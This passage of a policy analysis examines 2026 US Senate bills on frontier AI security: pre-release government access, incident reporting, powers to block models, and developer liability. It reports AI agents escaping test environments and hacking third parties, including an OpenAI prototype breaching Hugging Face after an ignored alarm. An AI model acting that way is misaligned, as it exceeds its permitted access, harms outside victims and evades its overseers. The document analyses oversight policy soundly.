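A provider that fails to give the NSA access faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The provider does not have to follow the guidance after receiving it. The minimum fine is a tenth of the minimum under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Suppose A's developer gives the NSA access 21 days before release, as the bill requires, but the agency has sent no guidance by the release date. The developer has not broken the access rule, so it should owe no penalty. A cautious lawyer might still advise waiting for the guidance, because the penalty clause mentions it. If many companies waited, a slow NSA would delay releases even though it has no power to forbid them.

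Suppose the developer releases A without giving the NSA access, keeps it on sale after a warning, and gives access on day 50. The minimum fine is $8 million if the NSA sends guidance on day 80, and $20 million if it sends guidance on day 200. The extra $12 million depends on how fast the NSA works, although the developer could stop the fine from growing by withdrawing A. It would be fairer to stop counting days once the NSA has had the model for 21 days.

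Before enforcing the rule, the Attorney General would have to notify the provider and give it seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. This grace period protects a small company like B's developer, which may not have realized that the bill covered its model. It also benefits a company that deliberately risks a violation. If the notice for A arrived on day 30 and the developer complied on day 37, it would have sold A for more than five weeks without a fine. Congress could limit the grace period to a provider's first violation.

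The clause does not work for open-weight models. A developer that has published A's weights cannot withdraw the copies, so it cannot meet the seven-day deadline or comply later. But the fine accrues only on days when a model "controlled by that person" is available, and the developer could argue that it no longer controls A. The fine might grow indefinitely or never begin, depending on how a court read those words. A fixed penalty for publishing weights without giving access would avoid both results.

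The bill sets no fine for failing to register a model. The Attorney General could perhaps ask a court to order registration, since the bill has that office enforce the whole section.

### Incidents, software flaws and stolen models

Under the bill, NIST and CISA would also set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents within a year, giving priority to serious incidents and those involving critical infrastructure. Companies, researchers and public bodies could report incidents voluntarily, and NIST would withhold the names of those affected unless they agreed to publication. Warner's office compared this to aviation safety reporting.

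The July break-in would probably count as a safety incident under the bill, since it increased the danger to another company's property. But OpenAI would have had no duty to report it, or the alarm of June 27. The bill also gives people who report incidents no protection from lawsuits, although it protects companies that share information under a separate intelligence programme. A company that feared a lawsuit might report only what was already public. By August, fifteen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more information about the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026).

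Another section addresses the number of software flaws that AI models now find. NIST would have 180 days to plan a reform of the National Vulnerability Database, which describes known flaws, and to start using AI to analyse new entries. It would also recommend which flaws to fix first. If a hospital's two technicians can install 10 patches a week and are notified of 200, knowing which to install first may protect the hospital better than hearing about more flaws.

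The government also finds software flaws and sometimes keeps them secret to use them for spying. Agencies decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. The bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to report on whether AI had changed the balance between those options. A secret flaw is useful to the government only while others do not know about it. If criminals with a free model are likely to find the same flaw within weeks, the case for telling the maker is much stronger.

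Under the last section, on model security, the NSA would share intelligence about theft and sabotage with American AI companies that serve the federal government, in a pilot programme lasting at least three years. The programme would cover theft of a model's weights and attempts to copy its abilities by querying it. The Board would also recommend security measures and ways to assess the risk from employees. None of this would require a company to protect its weights, whereas S. 5616 would have required developers to follow CISA's standards.

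### Young's voluntary alternative

Todd Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Senate, 2026) on February 26 with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. It would have NIST and the Energy Department set up test-beds that give priority to several risks, including "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", which Warner's bill does not name. Its provisions on CAISI resemble those in Blackburn's draft. But developers would choose whether to submit their models, and the test-bed rules would not require anyone to disclose information. Officials could therefore learn about a model like OpenAI's prototype only if the company offered it. Warner's bill would compel access to more models, but only before release, so neither bill would guarantee a test at the stage when the July attack happened.

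Warner's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass as written before the Congress ended. Warner put forward a second bill later in the year.

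## September to December 2026: competing Senate bills and no vote

In September 2026, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their bill to have the Energy Department test frontier models. Solender reported their letter on September 15, about a week after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten humanity. The senators cited hacking as a reason to act. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had broken into public websites and systems, and that this left no doubt such agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure".

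### Hacking as an argument for S. 2938

The bill does not contain the word "cyber", so it covers the attacks described in the letter only if they fit its general terms. An agent that breaks into a website nobody told it to enter fits the clause on loss of control. Such a break-in fits the clause on critical infrastructure less well, because few public websites are vital to the whole country.

S. 2938 does not address the problem of swarms, which are groups of agents, often copies of one model, working on the same task. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and running extra copies does not add to that total. It would not apply even if someone set 500 copies of Model B, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, to work on a single target, because Model B is below the threshold.

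Officials could underestimate the danger of a model above the threshold, such as Model A, if they tested one agent at a time. Suppose a single agent gets into a well-defended server in 2 out of 100 attempts. If 100 agents each try once and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure, but they can also share what they learn, which would raise it. The bill would allow, but not require, the Energy Department to test groups of agents.

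The larger mismatch is that S. 2938 restricts only release, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. To prevent a repeat, the senators would have needed to add rules for isolating dangerous tests and a duty to report when a model escapes from one.

Hawley made a better argument to reporters. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he welcomed the administration's informal testing and said he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. A voluntary programme can end whenever the president or the companies lose interest, which is a good reason for a law whether or not the law mentions cyber threats.

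Republican leaders were unreceptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could police themselves and warned that a moratorium on development would end the United States' lead over China, though S. 2938 contains no moratorium. President Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

Trump had some evidence for that, since the Commerce Department had used its export powers in June to force two Anthropic models offline. But those powers concern foreigners' access to technology, so they are a poor tool for regulating how an American company tests a model on its own servers. It is also uncertain whether criminal law applies, and Hawley soon proposed a second bill to settle the question.

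### Warner's second bill

Mark Warner's July bill would have given the National Security Agency access to frontier models 21 days before release. Two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, supported his second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

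The bill would require developers to give access 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Suppose A's developer plans to release it on March 1. The government would have access from February 8 under Warner's July bill and from January 15 under the second bill. The extra 24 days matter for cybersecurity because testers need time to build a realistic network, let A attack it repeatedly, and then try again with better tools and instructions. They also need time to tell a hospital's software supplier about any flaws A finds, and the supplier needs time to repair them.

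The 45-day wait seems acceptable for the developer. Lee and Barry estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so 45 days is between a fifth and a quarter of that lead. The developer can also use the time for its own final tests. But a longer wait also gives it more time to change the model after handing it over, a problem that Warner's July bill did not address.

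Grube says the duty applies to "any new models". That is probably shorthand, since a board that received every small company's translation program would have little time for A. If the duty did apply to every new model, it would at least cover B, which the compute threshold in S. 2938 excludes.

The reporting deadlines are a bigger change from S. 5616 and S. 2938, which did not directly require developers to report an attack. Suppose a gang uses an AI model to lock a hospital's records on May 1, and the model's developer discovers this the same day. With 30 days to report, the developer could wait until May 31, and by then the gang could have attacked dozens of other hospitals with the same method. With a 72-hour deadline, officials would know by May 4 and could warn other hospitals.

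The deadline would depend on whether the attack threatens national security. An attack on one hospital probably would not meet that test, while an attack through software that 300 hospitals use probably would. But the developer may not know on the first day how many hospitals use the software. A safer rule would require a notice within 72 hours for any serious cyberattack and a full report within 30 days. The notice could be a single page stating what happened, which model was involved, and whether the attack is still going on.

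The July break-in shows why the choice of reporting deadline matters. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, and the company made its public disclosure on July 21. If the alarm had started a 30-day period, the report would have been due on July 27, six days after the disclosure. A 72-hour period would have ended on June 30, and an official who read the report that day could have asked OpenAI why the test was still running.

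The duty would also have to cover models that a company is still testing and may never release, like OpenAI's prototype.

### Cruz's objection on September 29

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz's objection alone was enough to block it, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

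Schatz, one of the sponsors, told Grube that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm, and that the companies building them should not be the ones to regulate them. He did not claim to know whether AI would kill people on a large scale, but he wanted to reduce the chance. Kim, another sponsor, said at a hearing the next day that the country could not depend on voluntary commitments from companies, which might be "empty declarations".

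Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles most of these bills, and he was negotiating a competing one with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. If he had let Warner's bill through, the Senate would have adopted a Democratic text while his own talks were still going on, and without the committee stage at which senators normally amend a bill. That is a likely reason for his objection and a fair procedural point, because details such as the boundary between the two reporting deadlines need the scrutiny a committee can give.

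The sponsors probably expected an objection, since a major regulatory bill seldom passes by unanimous consent when the president opposes regulation. But requesting unanimous consent makes an opponent object in public. Warner promised to continue after the midterm elections on November 3 because he expected Congress to be away until then.

The Senate did pass a Warner bill on health care cybersecurity, which went to the House. Senators evidently find it easier to agree on helping hospitals defend themselves than on what AI developers should have to do. Better hospital defenses are useful against every attacker, including one using a free Chinese model. But a hospital with two technicians has a limited ability to stop attacks that become cheaper every few months.

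### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft

Cruz's bill had the best chance of passing because it involved both parties, the majority leader and the committee chair. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Aides told Roll Call that it grew out of an earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill on AI innovation and accountability, which a committee had approved in the previous Congress.

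Reuters gave the main account of its terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them, according to Stan. Nobody had published a text by September 14, so the details may have changed since. People who leak the terms of a negotiation also often have a stake in it.

The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to exercise a duty of care by designing their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also considering whether the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. A duty of care is ordinarily enforced only after someone gets hurt and sues, but this power would let the Secretary enforce it before any harm occurred.

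The proof for A might consist of the test in which only 8 out of 100 amateurs succeed, records of attempts to jailbreak the model, and a description of how the company watches for customers who are attacking someone. The Secretary would have to decide whether this was reasonable, and the answer would probably depend on what other developers do. If every large company checked the identity of customers who wanted help with hacking tools, a company that skipped the check would find it hard to defend itself. The standard could therefore rise without a new law, but it could also stay low if the whole industry was careless.

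The draft would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. The extent of the government's power was still under discussion. S. 5616 would also have let officials prohibit a release, but it provided for an appeal only within the Commerce Department.

A court is more independent than the official's boss, but it may be too slow for cyber threats. Suppose the government blocks A in January and the developer sues. If the judge takes eight months, attackers may be able to download an equivalent foreign model before the decision. The developer would therefore ask the judge to suspend the block during the case. If the judge agreed and the developer published A's weights the next day, a later ruling for the government could not undo the release. Congress could require a decision within, say,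 60 days and forbid open release until then.

### Whether "catastrophic risk" includes cyber

Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He did not list cyber threats. He may have given only the two examples that voters find most frightening, or he may have meant that the bill would cover only those two threats. If he meant the latter, the duty of care and the power to block would not apply to a model just because it could help shut down a power grid.

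The House *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, explicitly covers cyber threats. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill defines catastrophic risk to include non-public help with a "cyber weapon" and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers would also have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

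A severity threshold like that one would suit the Senate draft. A gang that used a model to steal from one florist would fall far below it. If the gang broke into 50 hospitals through a shared supplier and did $30 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.5 billion, and the bill would apply as long as the courts treated this as a single incident. If the bill listed only biological and nuclear threats, it would not cover even that attack.

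The omission would do more harm because the draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws. California's SB 53 already counts cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention among its catastrophic risks. If Congress replaced it with a federal law covering only biological and nuclear threats, autonomous cyberattacks would be less regulated than before. A bill could avoid this by preempting state law only on the risks it regulates.

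A reasonable argument for preemption is that a developer selling one model in 50 states would prefer one set of tests and one reporting deadline. Filling in several forms after an attack also takes a security team away from more important work. This argument supports replacing state rules with a federal rule on the same subject, which is a narrower step than removing a state rule without replacing it.

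### Cantwell and the dispute over testing

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks in mid-September, though she had given feedback earlier. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor on September 15, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, wrote that her public concerns pointed to a "rocky road" for a bill that was still the most likely to move that year.

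The hardest dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Because government experts have no product to sell, their involvement is a sensible minimum for cyber threats.

Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 with similar demands. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted Congress to let states go further than the federal rules. They cited models that had escaped oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes", and called for models to be examined before developers deploy them "both internally and externally".

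The word "internally" would have made the biggest practical difference. Of the bills already before the Senate, S. 2938 and Warner's July bill placed their main check just before release. If a developer had to pass an examination before running a new agent on its own network, examiners would see a model like OpenAI's prototype. They would have to work quickly, because engineers may start using several experimental versions in a single week. The law could require examinations only for versions that do clearly better on a short hacking test than the last one examined.

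By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, to concentrate on child safety. Any markup would now have to take place in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress, and Cruz said he was "frustrated by that."

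On October 7 Cantwell released her own comprehensive framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Like the April 2024 framework, it was not a bill, but it gave Democrats a position to bargain from if the talks resumed. Cruz would find it hard to win wide Democratic support for a bill over the objections of Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Neither party alone had the 60 votes needed to end debate.

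*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 24 that another proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Disclosure alone would not stop an attack, but it would help most if it covered which tests a company had run and how it isolated them, since outside researchers could then point out mistakes like an open internet connection.

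### The Hawley–Murphy bill on liability

Hawley meanwhile took a different approach, seeking to impose liability after an attack. He announced the plan on September 29, and by October 1 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would hold the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

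Under the plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley said that, as with any other product, an agent's maker should be responsible if its recklessness causes the agent to crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank.

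The clarification about criminal law addresses a problem with the main federal hacking law, which punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A company whose agent breaks into a supplier's server may not have intended the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in such cases, because legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind.

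He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Hawley's plan, announced the day before, required recklessness, which in law usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, falls between the two standards.

Two hypothetical cases, loosely modelled on the summer's events, show why the choice matters. In the first, staff see an alarm during a hacking test, realize that an agent has done something unexpected, and let the test continue. In the second, a contractor forgets to disconnect a test network from the internet. In both, an agent then damages a third party's website.

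| Standard | Staff ignore the alarm | Contractor forgets the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Developer might be liable | Developer probably not liable |
| Negligence | Developer probably liable | Someone probably liable, perhaps the contractor |
| Strict liability | Developer liable | Developer liable |

The website's owner suffers the same loss each time, but under a recklessness standard would probably recover nothing in the second case.

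The liability standard also affects how much a developer spends on prevention. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an escaped agent will cause $500 million in damage, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. The developer can halve that chance by spending $2 million to isolate its tests better. Under strict liability, this precaution saves the developer $2.5 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs. If victims can prove recklessness in only one case out of five, it saves just $500,000, so the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

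B's developer has ten employees and could never pay $500 million, so strict liability would add little deterrence. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the company's precautions before selling it a policy. But the insurer might also refuse to cover small firms at all, including some that make tools hospitals need.

A person who directs a cyberattack is already a criminal, so the question is whether the developer shares the blame. A company might be reckless if it sold A with its refusals switched off to anyone with a credit card, but probably not if those refusals were on and failed against a new and clever jailbreak.

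Liability based on conduct has a clear advantage over the older bills because it need not depend on how much computation went into a model. A court could hold B's developer responsible as readily as A's. Liability could also cover an attack by an unreleased prototype, which a check before release would miss. Neither advantage helps against an anonymous attacker using a foreign open-weight model, because the victim has nobody within reach to sue.

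Victims would also need evidence, but the logs showing an AI agent's part in an attack are on somebody else's servers. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception and similar dangers, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. He wanted it for tracking what agents do, but courts could use it equally well. The record may not accurately explain why a model acted, but it could at least show which server the model was trying to enter and when. Combined with the incident reports in Warner's bill, these records would make a liability law much easier to use.

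Hobbhahn also recommended evaluating models during development and internal use. These evaluations would complement liability, which is a poor remedy for the worst attacks. If an agent shut down a national power grid, no company could pay for all the damage, and compensation could not reverse the deaths of patients.

Ohm pointed out that existing law provides some remedies. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, for example if a company falsely advertises that it isolates dangerous tests. Victims can also sue under state law on negligence and defective products. Those remedies depend partly on how Congress writes any preemption clause, because a clause that overrode state law too broadly could take away the lawsuits that Hawley wanted to make easier.

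Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida stressed that the United States must stay ahead. A liability law would impose some costs on American developers that Chinese ones avoid. But it would not make American developers wait for permission, so a company that contained its agents well could release models as fast as before. Ashley Moody of Florida asked the witnesses about information sharing and incident reporting, which suggests that the parties may be closest on reporting.

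### The White House accord and the end of the Congress

The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, the day of Cruz's objection, AI executives signed an accord at the White House. According to Roll Call, it set out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, the arrangement that Schatz objected to.

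Lack of time was the main obstacle to the Senate bills. Senators who wanted a law in 2026 had only the lame-duck session, a few weeks that are also needed for spending bills and nominations. When senators cannot get a separate vote, they usually try to attach their proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A short provision on reporting cyber incidents would be easier to pass this way than a new regulator or a power to block models, because members have little time to debate what leaders add at the end.

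Any of these bills not enacted by the end of the 119th Congress on January 3, 2027 will expire, as S. 5616 did two years earlier.
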